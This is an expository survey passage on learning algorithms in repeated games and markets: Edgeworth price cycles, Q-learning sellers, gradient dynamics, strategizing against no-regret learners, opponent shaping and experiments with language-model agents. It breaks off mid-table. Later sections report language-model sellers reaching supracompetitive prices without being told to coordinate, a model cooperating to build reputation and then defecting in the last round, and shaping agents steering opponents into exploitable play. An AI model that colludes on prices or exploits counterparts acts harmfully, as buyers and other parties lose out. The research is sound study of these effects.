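Patient firms that alternate moves each earn at least about a quarter of the monopoly profit in every symmetric equilibrium. They would earn almost nothing if they moved simultaneously and ignored price history. So when Maskin and Tirole let firms choose their own timing, the firms alternated. Firms in this market prefer short commitments because they can't respond to undercutting while their prices are fixed. But in the corresponding model of quantity competition, a longer commitment helps the firm that makes it.

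Later work found cycles in less simplified markets. Noel (2004), in *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, computed equilibria for markets with three firms, differentiated goods or capacity limits, and many contained cycles. Whether prices cycle can also depend on the size of the price steps. In *Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets with discrete prices* (2025), sellers took turns playing their best responses in a market with partly loyal customers. Prices settled when the smallest possible price change was 5 or 0.8, and cycled when it was 0.02. Small steps make undercutting more tempting because a seller can win customers while giving up very little on each sale.

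### Q-learning sellers in the same market

Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* tested whether Q-learning sellers would find these equilibria by trial and error. Two sellers took turns setting prices in Maskin and Tirole's market, and each saw only its rival's current price. Both weighted the next period 0.95 times as much as the current one. Klein ran 1,000 simulations of up to 500,000 periods each.

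With the seven prices in the table, 667 of the 1,000 runs ended in a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark. In 241 of those, the sellers earned the joint monopoly profit. Prices were constant in all 667 runs and mostly cycled in the others. In the 241 monopoly runs, Klein then forced one seller to cut its price. This set off a price war that cost the seller more than it had gained from the cut, and prices returned to the monopoly level after a few periods.

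Klein's competitive benchmark was the profit from a price cycle, about half of the joint monopoly profit. Klein chose it because patient firms that take turns setting prices can earn more than they would by pricing at cost, even without colluding.

When Klein divided the same price range into 24 steps instead of six, the sellers almost never reached an equilibrium. Prices fell in small steps and occasionally jumped back up. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but the sellers didn't share them evenly. The same seller always bore the cost of restarting the cycle by raising its price, and its rival could rely on it to do so.

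Maskin and Tirole's firms share this cost by randomizing, which Q-learning sellers can't do once they stop experimenting. In Klein's cycles, only the seller with the higher profit was playing a best response. If the benchmark is an equal split of the profits, that seller exploited its rival.

The experiment dates from when Q-learning was the standard method in this research. Den Boer and colleagues' objection that Q-learning takes too long to matter to a firm also applies here. Frick tested faster algorithms, but only with simultaneous moves, so we can't infer from those results whether newer algorithms would cycle when they take turns.

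Later work by Conjeaud and colleagues also casts doubt on Klein's suggestion that regulators could prevent this kind of collusion by making sellers update their prices simultaneously, as long as the sellers couldn't use past prices. In their simulations, simultaneous updates kept prices high among sellers that didn't see their rivals' prices.

### How learners circle an equilibrium

Learning agents can also cycle in games where the players can't gain by cooperating. In matching pennies, one player wins when the coins match and the other wins when they differ. Let y be the matching player's probability of showing heads minus its probability of showing tails, and let x be the same for the other player. The matching player earns xy on average, and the other player loses that amount, so it tries to minimize xy. At the equilibrium, x and y are both 0.

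Suppose each player learns by gradient steps, which means that it shifts its strategy slightly in the direction that would most improve its payoff. With a step size of 0.1, one player lowers x by 0.1y and the other raises y by 0.1x. If they do this simultaneously, their squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²)

The squared distance therefore grows by 1% each round, wherever the players start. They circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds and end each loop about 37% farther from it. Since x and y must stay between −1 and 1, the players eventually reach those limits.

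Now suppose the players alternate, so that y responds to the new value of x. In this case, the quantity

x² + y² − 0.1xy

stays exactly the same from round to round. If the players start at x = 0.5 and y = 0, their distance from the equilibrium always stays between about 0.49 and 0.51. They neither escape nor get any closer.

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the difference geometrically. If players could adjust continuously, they would move around the equilibrium in a circle. A simultaneous step follows a tangent to the circle, so it lands slightly outside. Alternating steps approximate continuous movement much better. Bailey and colleagues prove that if strategies are unbounded and the steps aren't too large, alternating play keeps returning close to where it started. They also prove that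 an agent using these steps has bounded regret however its opponent updates, which means its total shortfall against any fixed strategy stays below a constant.

### Good averages, unstable play

A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero. When two such learners play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, but their current strategies may not.

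Bailey and colleagues review the theorems on when play fails to settle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) showed that under a broad family of no-regret methods, including gradient steps, play cycles around the equilibrium if agents adjust continuously. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that under the same methods, play moves away from the equilibrium when agents update simultaneously in separate rounds. This happens whatever the step size, even if the steps shrink over time or the two agents use different methods from the family. Later work found that play can also be chaotic, so tiny differences in the agents' starting points grow exponentially.

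Average strategies can converge to equilibrium faster when agents take turns. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. It proves that with alternating gradient steps, the error in the average strategies is at most a constant divided by the number of rounds. For simultaneous steps, the known bound is a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds. Playing 100 times as many rounds therefore cuts the error bound by a factor of 100 when agents alternate and 10 when they move simultaneously.

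Play still cycles despite this improvement, which doesn't extend to every learning method. Nan and colleagues cite a 2025 result that alternation can't provide the faster rate for fictitious play, in which each agent best-responds to the other's average past behavior.

A designer who trains agents in advance can deploy the average strategy from training. Agents that keep learning while they interact play their current strategies, so it matters whether those strategies converge. Several changes to the update rule can make them converge. In the extragradient method, each agent computes a trial step and finds the direction that would improve its payoff if both agents had taken their trial steps. It then moves in that direction from its original position. The table compares this method with ordinary gradient steps in the game with payoff xy and step size 0.1.

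| Update rule | Squared distance from equilibrium | Path |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous gradient steps** | Multiplied by 1.01 each round | Spirals outward |
| **Alternating gradient steps** | Stays within about 5% of a constant | Circles |
| **Extragradient steps** | Multiplied by 0.9901 each round | Spirals inward |

Optimistic methods have a similar effect, but they predict the next change from the last two rounds instead of taking a trial step. Bailey and colleagues also mention methods with negative momentum, in which each step partly reverses the previous one. These results are for zero-sum games in which both agents use a suitable method. They don't guarantee that sellers' prices will settle, since a market isn't zero-sum.

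### Cycles that shorten the journey

A cycle can leave all the agents better off than a stable equilibrium would. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) simulates 100 drivers who repeatedly choose between three routes called up, down and cross. The cross route takes 1 + c, where c is the share of drivers who choose it. Each of the other routes takes 1 + c plus the share of drivers who choose that route. The cross route is therefore never slower for an individual driver, and at the Nash equilibrium everyone takes it and each trip takes 2.

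If half the drivers took the up route and half took the down route, each trip would take only 1.5. But any driver could then switch to the cross route and arrive in about 1. Closing the cross route would shorten everyone's trip, a result known as the Braess paradox.

The drivers were Q-learners that kept one estimate for each route and picked a route at random 1% of the time. Each simulation ran for 100,000 rounds, with 40 repetitions per setting. At many settings, travel times repeatedly dropped toward 1.5 and then slowly rose again instead of settling at 2.

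The drivers updated only the estimate for the route they had just taken, so their estimates for the other routes were out of date. This delay resembles the one that makes Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless algorithms alternate between cooperation and defection. The cycles could disappear when drivers also learned how long the other routes would have taken and updated all three estimates at the same rate. Average travel times generally got longer with this extra information.

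The learning rate also affected average travel times. This rate is the fraction of the gap between an old estimate and the latest result that a driver closes with each update. Travel times were lowest on average when every driver used a rate between 0.6 and 0.8, which also produced short cycles with sharp drops.

Drivers choosing their own learning rates wouldn't all pick a rate in that range. If everyone else uses 0.6, a single driver does best with about 0.01, because slow learning averages out the noise others create. If everyone else learns slowly, a fast learner does better because it can exploit changes sooner. The researchers found no learning rate that was an equilibrium when everyone used it. Each driver also gains from information about the routes it didn't take, although the group does worse when everyone has it.

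Carissimo and colleagues conclude that price cycles with high average prices would be evidence that the designers of pricing algorithms had colluded on their learning rates. That seems too strong, because the experiments involved a road network, not a market, and firms could have the same learning rate because they bought the same software and kept its default settings.

Firms may also choose learning speeds that keep prices high for longer, even without an agreement. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), two firms choose how fast their algorithms learn in a Prisoner's Dilemma where prices don't cycle and always end up low. A faster algorithm cuts its price sooner, which helps its owner directly. But if undercutting gains more against a low-price rival than against a high-price one, a faster algorithm also makes the rival's algorithm cut its price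 sooner. In one example, a firm whose rival learns at speed 1 does best at a speed of about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, for some payoffs and starting prices, both firms choose moderate speeds in equilibrium, which can prolong high prices.

### Who loses from a cycle

In the road network, no route takes longer than 2, the travel time at the Nash equilibrium, so a cycle can't make any trip slower than at equilibrium. Drivers are worse off only compared with an even split between the up and down routes.

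In Maskin and Tirole's example of a price cycle with very patient firms, the lower of the two prices averages about 0.26, compared with 0.50 at the constant monopoly price and 0 if firms priced at cost. On average, buyers are better off with the cycle than with a stable monopoly price, but worse off than with competition. The price a buyer pays depends on when they buy, since it can be 0.67 near the top of the cycle and 0 at the bottom.

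A predictable cycle lets buyers wait for the low prices, at the sellers' expense. Conjeaud and colleagues note that random timing protects sellers against these buyers as well as against rivals.

A predictable player can be exploited even when the averages look perfect. Suppose two players of matching pennies take alternating gradient steps and circle the equilibrium at a distance of about 0.5. Over a full loop, each shows heads half the time and breaks even. But someone who could see one player's current probabilities and bet 1 each round on that player's next move would win about 0.32 per round on average.

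## How a leader can exploit a follower that learns

A player that knows a learner's current action probabilities can profit by predicting its next move. A leader can do more. The follower learns from the leader's actions, so the leader can choose them to influence what the follower does later.

Suppose a leader and a follower play the same game for T rounds. They choose simultaneously in each round and see each other's actions afterward. The leader doesn't announce a commitment, but if it plays the same way for long enough, a follower that learns will respond as though the leader had announced one.

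### Regret and swap regret

If the leader plays aₜ and the follower plays bₜ in round t, and u is the follower's payoff, the follower's regret is its shortfall against the best single action:

Regret = max over b of Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Swap regret is how much more the follower would have earned by replacing one action with another wherever it played it:

Swap regret = max over π of Σ [u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

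Here π assigns a replacement to each action. Whatever the leader does, a no-swap-regret learner's swap regret per round shrinks toward zero, just as a no-regret learner's regret per round does. Swap regret is never smaller than regret.

The table below simplifies a game from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019). The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Mid | Follower plays Right |
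|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The follower plays Left for the first 550 rounds and Right for the last 450. It earns 50 from Left before the leader switches, loses 50 from Left afterward, and earns nothing from Right, so its total is 0. It would also have earned 0 by always playing Mid or always playing Right, and −450 by always playing Left, so its regret is 0.

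But if the follower had played Mid in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right, it would have earned 450 more, so its swap regret is 450, or 0.45 per round. Deng and colleagues show that with two actions every no-regret learner is also a no-swap-regret learner, so the gap between regret and swap regret can persist only if the follower has at least three actions.

### Why the leader can count on its Stackelberg value

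A leader that knows the follower's payoffs can earn about its Stackelberg value V against any no-regret learner by playing its best commitment every round. Suppose the follower's best response to this commitment beats every other reply by at least κ per round.

1. Each round in which the follower plays another reply adds at least κ to its regret, on average.
2. If its total regret is at most R, it plays other replies in at most R/κ rounds.
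3. The leader averages V in the remaining rounds. If each exception costs it at most D, it earns at least VT − DR/κ in total.
4. R/T shrinks toward zero, so the leader's average payoff approaches V or better.

If the best commitment leaves the follower indifferent between two replies, κ is zero and the argument fails. The leader then has to shift its probabilities slightly, as it would against a follower that estimates them from samples. Deng and colleagues prove that the leader can do this while losing an arbitrarily small amount of payoff, provided the follower has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that other actions always match or beat.

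How far the leader should shift depends on how fast the follower learns. Exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an upper bound of 2√(ln k / T) on the algorithm's regret per round, for k actions, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1.

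In Conitzer's table, the leader's Stackelberg value is 2.5. If the leader plays D 51% of the time, the follower can choose the wrong reply in up to 8.3% of a million rounds under this bound, and the leader is guaranteed an average of only 2.32. If the leader plays D 60% of the time, each mistake lowers the follower's expected payoff by ten times as much, and the leader is guaranteed 2.38.

This guarantee can fail when there are two followers. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which two no-regret learners keep the leader's payoff below its Stackelberg value. The usual definition of that value assumes that the followers reach a Nash equilibrium between themselves, but no-regret learners may coordinate in other ways.

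### Training a habit, then changing course

The follower's odd behavior in the 1,000-round example matches that of a learner that always plays the action with the best total payoff so far.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Follower plays | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1–500** | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| **501–550** | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
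| **551–1,000** | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

Once the leader has switched to Bottom, the follower's best response is Mid. But Mid built up a total of −500 while the leader was playing Top, and it needs 500 rounds to recover. Right has a total of 0 and looks better until then, so the follower plays Right and the leader collects 2 per round.

The leader's Stackelberg value in this game is 0. If it commits to playing Top less than half the time, the follower replies with Mid and the leader earns −2. Otherwise, the leader earns at most 0. But it averages 0.9 if it changes its play halfway through.

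A follower that always picks the action with the highest total so far is a simplification. It isn't a no-regret learner, because an opponent that can predict its choices can make every one of them bad. Exponential weights avoids this problem by randomizing, but it still gives little probability to an action whose total is far behind. Algorithms with this property are called mean-based. Deng and colleagues prove that the two-phase schedule works against all of them, and that the leader's average payoff can approach 1 as the game gets longer. The leader doesn't have to watch the follower, but it must know when the game will end. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, the follower would switch to Mid and the leader would lose 2 per round.

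Whether this is exploitation depends on the benchmark. The follower loses nothing relative to the Stackelberg outcome, where it would also earn 0, but it loses 450 relative to playing Mid in place of Right.

### What a no-swap-regret learner prevents

If the follower is a no-swap-regret learner, the leader can't keep its average payoff above V by any fixed amount. Deng and colleagues prove this for two players with finitely many actions who repeat the same game without discounting. The result holds even if the leader knows the follower's algorithm and adapts to everything the follower does.

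To see why, take only the rounds in which the follower plays Right. Over those rounds, the leader's play averages out to some mix of Top and Bottom. If another action were a clearly better reply to that mix, the follower would have high swap regret. So Right must be close to a best response, and the leader can't have earned much more than it would by committing to that mix openly. The same holds for the rounds in which the follower plays Left or Mid. An ordinary no-regret learner also limits the leader to V if the learner has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

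Hartline explains how such a learner avoids the two-phase trap. For each action, it keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played that action. When it moves from Left to Right, it starts a new record, in which Mid immediately does better than Right. One standard construction runs a copy of a no-regret algorithm for each action, and its best known version needs about k times as many rounds to reach the same bound on regret.

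*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that only algorithms with low swap regret protect the follower in every game. Against any other algorithm, there is a game in which the leader can beat its own Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. The game in the proof is rather artificial, since the leader has 2ᴺ actions when the follower has N.

The protection can also take a long time to work. In a game based on one of Hartline's examples, the follower loses only 0.01 by choosing the reply that the leader prefers, while the leader gains 1. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, but a follower with a swap regret of just 0.005 per round could choose that reply half the time, which would earn the leader 0.5. Hartline also notes that games with private information, and games with several moves in each round, require stronger conditions than low swap regret.

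### What the leader has to know and compute

The leader's guarantee depends on knowing the follower's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that a leader without this knowledge can't always steer a no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome. They construct two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs. For any method the leader uses, there is some no-regret follower against which the leader falls short of its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the games. A learner can make some unprofitable moves and still be no-regret, and these moves can keep the leader from working out the learner's payoffs.

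This is a worst case, because the proof tailors the follower's algorithm to the leader's method. The leader can succeed if it knows more about how the follower updates. Zhang and colleagues have the leader experiment for a small share of the rounds to estimate the follower's best responses, then commit to a mixed strategy that leaves room for error in the estimates. This works, for example, if the follower has two actions and always adjusts its strategy in a direction that raises its payoff.

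A leader that meets a different type of follower each round faces a harder problem. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026), each follower plays a best response, but the leader doesn't know what payoffs the followers might have. If the leader sees only the followers' actions, its total loss can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write those payoffs. With 32-bit numbers, the loss can be on the order of 2⁶⁴. If the leader also learns each follower's type after the round, its loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

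A leader may be unable to find its best plan even when it knows both players' payoffs and the follower's exact learning rule. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows this for mean-based followers. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best sequence of actions, even if the leader can randomize. In zero-sum games the problem is easy, because the leader does nearly as well as possible by best-responding to the follower's current probabilities.

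The hardness result applies to finding a nearly optimal plan in large games built to encode a difficult puzzle. Finding a merely profitable plan can be simple, as the two-phase example shows. It would be unwise to rely on computational difficulty to protect a mean-based learner in a small market.

### A follower that misleads the leader

The followers so far have been algorithms that react to the past. A far-sighted follower may also change its behavior to influence what the leader learns about it. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a well-known result about a seller who repeatedly meets a patient buyer with a fixed private value for the good. If the seller commits in advance to a pricing policy, no policy earns more on average than charging the best fixed price in every round.

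In one example, the buyer's value is equally likely to be 8, 35 or 96. The best fixed price is 96, which one buyer in three accepts, so the seller averages 32 per round. Suppose the seller instead charges 96 in the first of two rounds and drops to 35 in the second if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a value of 96 gains nothing by accepting the first price and 61 by waiting for the second, so every buyer refuses the first price. The seller averages 11.67 per round.

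Albert and colleagues show that a small change makes learning profitable. If the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61, its best fixed policy is to randomize between 22 and 61 so that the price averages 35. This earns 23.33 per round. But the seller can also charge 61 in the first round, repeat it if the buyer accepts, and switch to the random price if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 70 over the two rounds by accepting 61 both times, but only 61 on average by refusing first and then buying at the random price. It therefore accepts, which reveals its high value, and the seller averages 26.17 per round.

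The difference is that the high-value buyer now has something to lose by pretending. At a price of 96, honesty earned it nothing.

Albert and colleagues study games in which the follower's payoffs are drawn at random. They prove that the probability that the leader benefits from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows, provided that no single action is always best for the leader. This suggests that the pricing result is a special case. However, the leader in their proof uses what it has learned only in the last round, because using it earlier could give followers a reason to pretend to be a different type. The theorem therefore shows that the leader usually gains something from learning, but the gain per round could be very small in a long relationship.

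### Choosing an algorithm is a commitment

A firm that installs a learning algorithm and leaves it running has committed to a reaction rule, because the algorithm fixes how the firm will respond to every possible history. Choosing the algorithm is therefore a first move, and an opponent that understands the algorithm can plan its own moves with those responses in mind.

*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies which algorithm an agent should commit to when it knows only the probabilities of its opponent's possible payoffs. If the agent restricts itself to no-regret algorithms, it can compute the best one efficiently. The paper cites an earlier proof that, in some games, another algorithm does at least as well as exponential weights against every possible opponent and better against some.

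The best no-regret algorithm may have a simple form. It offers the opponent a particular pattern of play and follows it as long as the opponent does. If the opponent departs from the pattern, the algorithm switches to no-swap-regret learning, which the opponent can't manipulate.

### High prices without threats

When one firm has committed to a learning algorithm, a rival can raise prices without making threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where two sellers have no costs and the cheaper one makes the sale. Buyers will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1, and the Nash equilibrium price is close to zero. The first firm installs a no-regret algorithm, and the second sees this and chooses its own pricing policy. The first firm is still the follower in the pricing rounds, because it adapts to whatever the second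 firm does.

Suppose the second firm ignores the first and picks a random price between 0 and 1 every round. If the first firm charges p, it sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. Its algorithm therefore learns to charge about 0.5 and earns about 0.25. The second firm sells whenever its random price is below 0.5, and earns about 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

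The second firm can do better by choosing its probabilities differently. Suppose its price exceeds any p between 0.37 and 1 with probability 0.37/p, and equals 1 with probability 0.37. The first firm then earns 0.37 on average at any price in that range. By putting slightly more probability on a price of 1, the second firm can lead the first firm's algorithm to charge just under 1. The second firm then makes most of the sales and also earns about 0.37. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find the same values numerically, with an average price of about 0.74.

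More generally, they prove that if the first firm uses any no-regret algorithm, and the second earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both firms earn a fixed share of the monopoly profit, however small the price steps. They also consider a narrower case, where the first firm's algorithm has low swap regret and the second firm keeps drawing from its best price distribution, which is close to the one just described. They prove that neither firm could then gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm, even one that used threats. This contradicts the view, shared by Calvano and colleagues, that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to optimize.

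The second firm still faces something like a deterrent. If it began to undercut regularly, the first firm's algorithm would learn to charge less, and both firms would earn less. Nobody designed that response as a punishment, and a regulator searching the code would not find a threat.

Testing both firms' regret would work better. When the first firm charges just under 1 every round, the second could earn nearly 1 by always undercutting it slightly, so its regret is about 0.6 per round. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues stress that both firms need low swap regret for competition to follow. They also prove that prices become competitive when both firms use mean-based no-regret algorithms, but their bound on the time this takes grows faster than k³ᵏ, where k is the number of possible prices. With 20 prices, that is more than 10⁷⁸ rounds. Actual convergence may be far quicker, but the theorem does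 not guarantee this.

Prices can also rise when neither firm plans around the other. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026), each firm fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, without accounting for rivals' prices, then charges the price that would be most profitable if the line were correct.

The earlier price market, where a firm sells 8.4 minus its own price plus half its rival's, shows how this goes wrong. A firm that raises its price by 1 alone loses 1 unit of sales, but if both firms do so, each loses only half a unit. Firms whose prices have always moved together will therefore estimate their sales as 8.4 minus half their price and charge 8.40, the joint monopoly price, rather than the Nash price of 5.60.

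Baek and colleagues show that prices can start moving together even if the firms' early experiments were independent. If both firms begin with similar prices on the same side of the Nash price, their updates push both prices in the same direction, and the resulting correlation never fully disappears. In simulations based on the Boston rental market, prices also ended above the Nash level for a wide range of starting points. Unlike the second firm in the previous example, these firms are making a mistake, which a firm could correct by including its rivals' prices in its estimates.

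### Why a firm might choose a slow learner

A firm can also influence its rival by choosing how fast its own algorithm learns. The payoffs below, from Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' model of this choice, show why a moderate speed can be best.

| | Firm 2 charges high | Firm 2 charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 charges high** | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| **Firm 1 charges low** | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

A firm gains 1 by switching to the low price if its rival's price is high (9 instead of 8), and 2 if its rival's price is low (−1 instead of −3). Each algorithm follows the gradient of its payoff, so it moves toward the low price faster when it has more to gain. If firm 1 still charges the high price 90% of the time, firm 2's algorithm moves at 0.55 times its chosen learning rate. Once firm 1 always charges the low price, firm 2's algorithm moves at the full rate. This faster learning hurts firm 1, which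 earns 9 while firm 2 charges the high price but −1 once firm 2 also charges the low price.

The firms start by charging the high price 90% of the time and choose their learning rates once. They discount later profits at a rate of 1 per unit of time. In a numerical solution, the firms are in equilibrium when both learn at a rate of about 0.48. At that rate, both settle on the low price after about 2.5 units of time, compared with 1.2 if both learned at a rate of 1. In the cases where Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists, the chosen rate is proportional to the discount rate, so more patient firms choose slower algorithms and keep prices high for longer.

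The result depends on the payoffs. If the 9 were an 11, a firm would gain 3 by undercutting a high-price rival and only 2 by matching a low-price one. A faster algorithm would then slow its rival down, and each firm would always want to learn faster. The model also has only two prices and doesn't let firms change their learning rates later. Still, it shows that a regulator can't judge an algorithm only by where its prices end up.

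### Learners that anticipate each other's updates

Firms in that model influence each other's learning only through a speed they fix in advance. In opponent shaping, a learner accounts for its opponent's next update each time it updates its own strategy.

The same table shows how this works when both firms charge the high price 90% of the time. An ordinary gradient learner loses about 0.011 for each percentage point it adds to its probability of charging the high price, so it moves toward the low price. If firm 1 is a shaping learner, it first predicts its rival's update. If the rival takes a gradient step of size 0.2, its probability of charging the high price will fall from 90% to 68%. But for each percentage point firm 1 adds to its own probability, the rival's falls by 0.2 percentage points less, which raises firm 1's payoff by about 0.022. Once the rival has moved, adding that point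 directly reduces firm 1's payoff by only about 0.013, so firm 1 gains by moving toward the high price.

Foerster and colleagues introduced this approach in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary gradient learners mostly ended up defecting, while two shaping learners mostly learned something close to tit for tat and cooperated. In repeated matching pennies, the shaping learners settled at the equilibrium.

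Their method needs a model of how the opponent updates, and it assumes the opponent is an ordinary learner, so when two shaping learners meet, each models the other wrongly. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu and colleagues did without such a model by having the shaping agent learn by trial and error over many complete runs of its opponent's learning. Against ordinary learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent found an extortion strategy, which gives the opponent a reason to cooperate while the agent keeps most of the gains. When two agents were trained this way against each other, they cooperated.

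The same ability can therefore lead to cooperation when both agents can shape each other and to exploitation when only one can. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) found both effects with language models that kept training as they played. The shaping models steered their opponents toward exploitable play in the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken, and improved joint results in games where the players' interests aligned more closely.

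## How language-model agents behave in repeated games and markets

The language models in those shaping experiments kept training as they played. In most other experiments the model stays fixed, and an agent can adapt to a partner only by reading the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. The agent's response to timing and visibility therefore depends on how it uses that record.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models of its time play ten-round games. One was Battle of the Sexes, in which two players each choose football or ballet. If both choose football, the first player earns 10 and the second earns 7; if both choose ballet, these payoffs are reversed; and if their choices differ, both earn nothing. People often take turns getting their preferred option, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a program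 that switched options every round.

Against a program that alternated between two options, GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time. The players chose the same option in only half the rounds, so GPT-4 averaged 5 points per round, when it could have averaged 8.5 by alternating too. Yet GPT-4 could recognize the pattern, because when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 onward. Holding out for the preferred option might work against a partner that learns to give way, but this program kept alternating whatever GPT-4 did. GPT-4 coordinated better when it had to write down a prediction before choosing.

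GPT-4 was also unforgiving in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It never cooperated again with a program that defected once and then always cooperated. This is less clearly a mistake, because GPT-4 earned more by defecting against a partner that would cooperate anyway.

Later models coordinate better, though unevenly. By the end of the repeated Battle of the Sexes games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o did moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate. These scores don't show whether any of the models learned to take turns, because two agents can also coordinate perfectly if one always gives way.

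### When agents know which round is last

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models scored fairly similarly in coordination games, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt specified ten rounds, so a player that reasons backward from the last round and cares only about its own payoff should defect in every round.

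Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. This resembles a player that builds a reputation for cooperating, then defects when nobody can punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people. It responded to its partner's moves, cooperating 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and about 5% of the time after its partner defected.

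These behaviors don't carry over reliably from one model version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%.

Knowing when the game would end had a stronger effect in Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each period, two agents chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. An agent's payoff was highest if it attacked alone, lower if neither attacked, lower still if both did, and lowest if only the other agent attacked. In the baseline, the agents didn't know that the game would stop after ten periods. Each other treatment changed one feature of the baseline. Four models played 20 games per treatment, always against copies of themselves.

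| Treatment | Games that ended in an attack | Attacks that came in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| **Three agents instead of two** | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| **Known last period** | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| **Public messages** | 43% | 33 of 34 |

The effect of a known last period matched the theory for all four models. Even Anthropic's Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline, ended every such game with an attack. The other rates are harder to compare with theory because the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values, so an agent can't work out whether several periods of peace are worth more than one successful attack.

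When agents could exchange messages, first-period attacks fell from 51 games to 33. No agent had read a message by then, because agents submitted their action and message together and could read the other's message only in the next period. They must have been reacting to the prompt's mention of messages or to the prospect of talking later. Chupilkin attributes the effect of messages to signaling and reciprocity, which doesn't fit this timing.

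In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let players talk before they acted. Most of the 234 participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% after a single chat before the game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and then played much like tit for tat, which probably left little to negotiate.

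### Four models in one market

The best-known market experiment with language models is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). As Lee recounts, it put GPT-4 sellers in the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. The prompt gave them the goal of maximizing long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. The sellers reached supracompetitive prices within a few dozen rounds, whereas Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went, and concern about price wars often appeared in the sellers' written plans.

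Lee adapted this design for four sellers and four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee tested 11 market compositions. In four, every seller used the same model; in six, two sellers used one model and two used another; and in the last, each seller used a different model. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the results over the last 50. The Nash price was 1.33 and the joint monopoly price was 2.05.

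| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled | Index by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini only** | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | – |
| **Claude only** | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | – |
| **DeepSeek only** | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | – |
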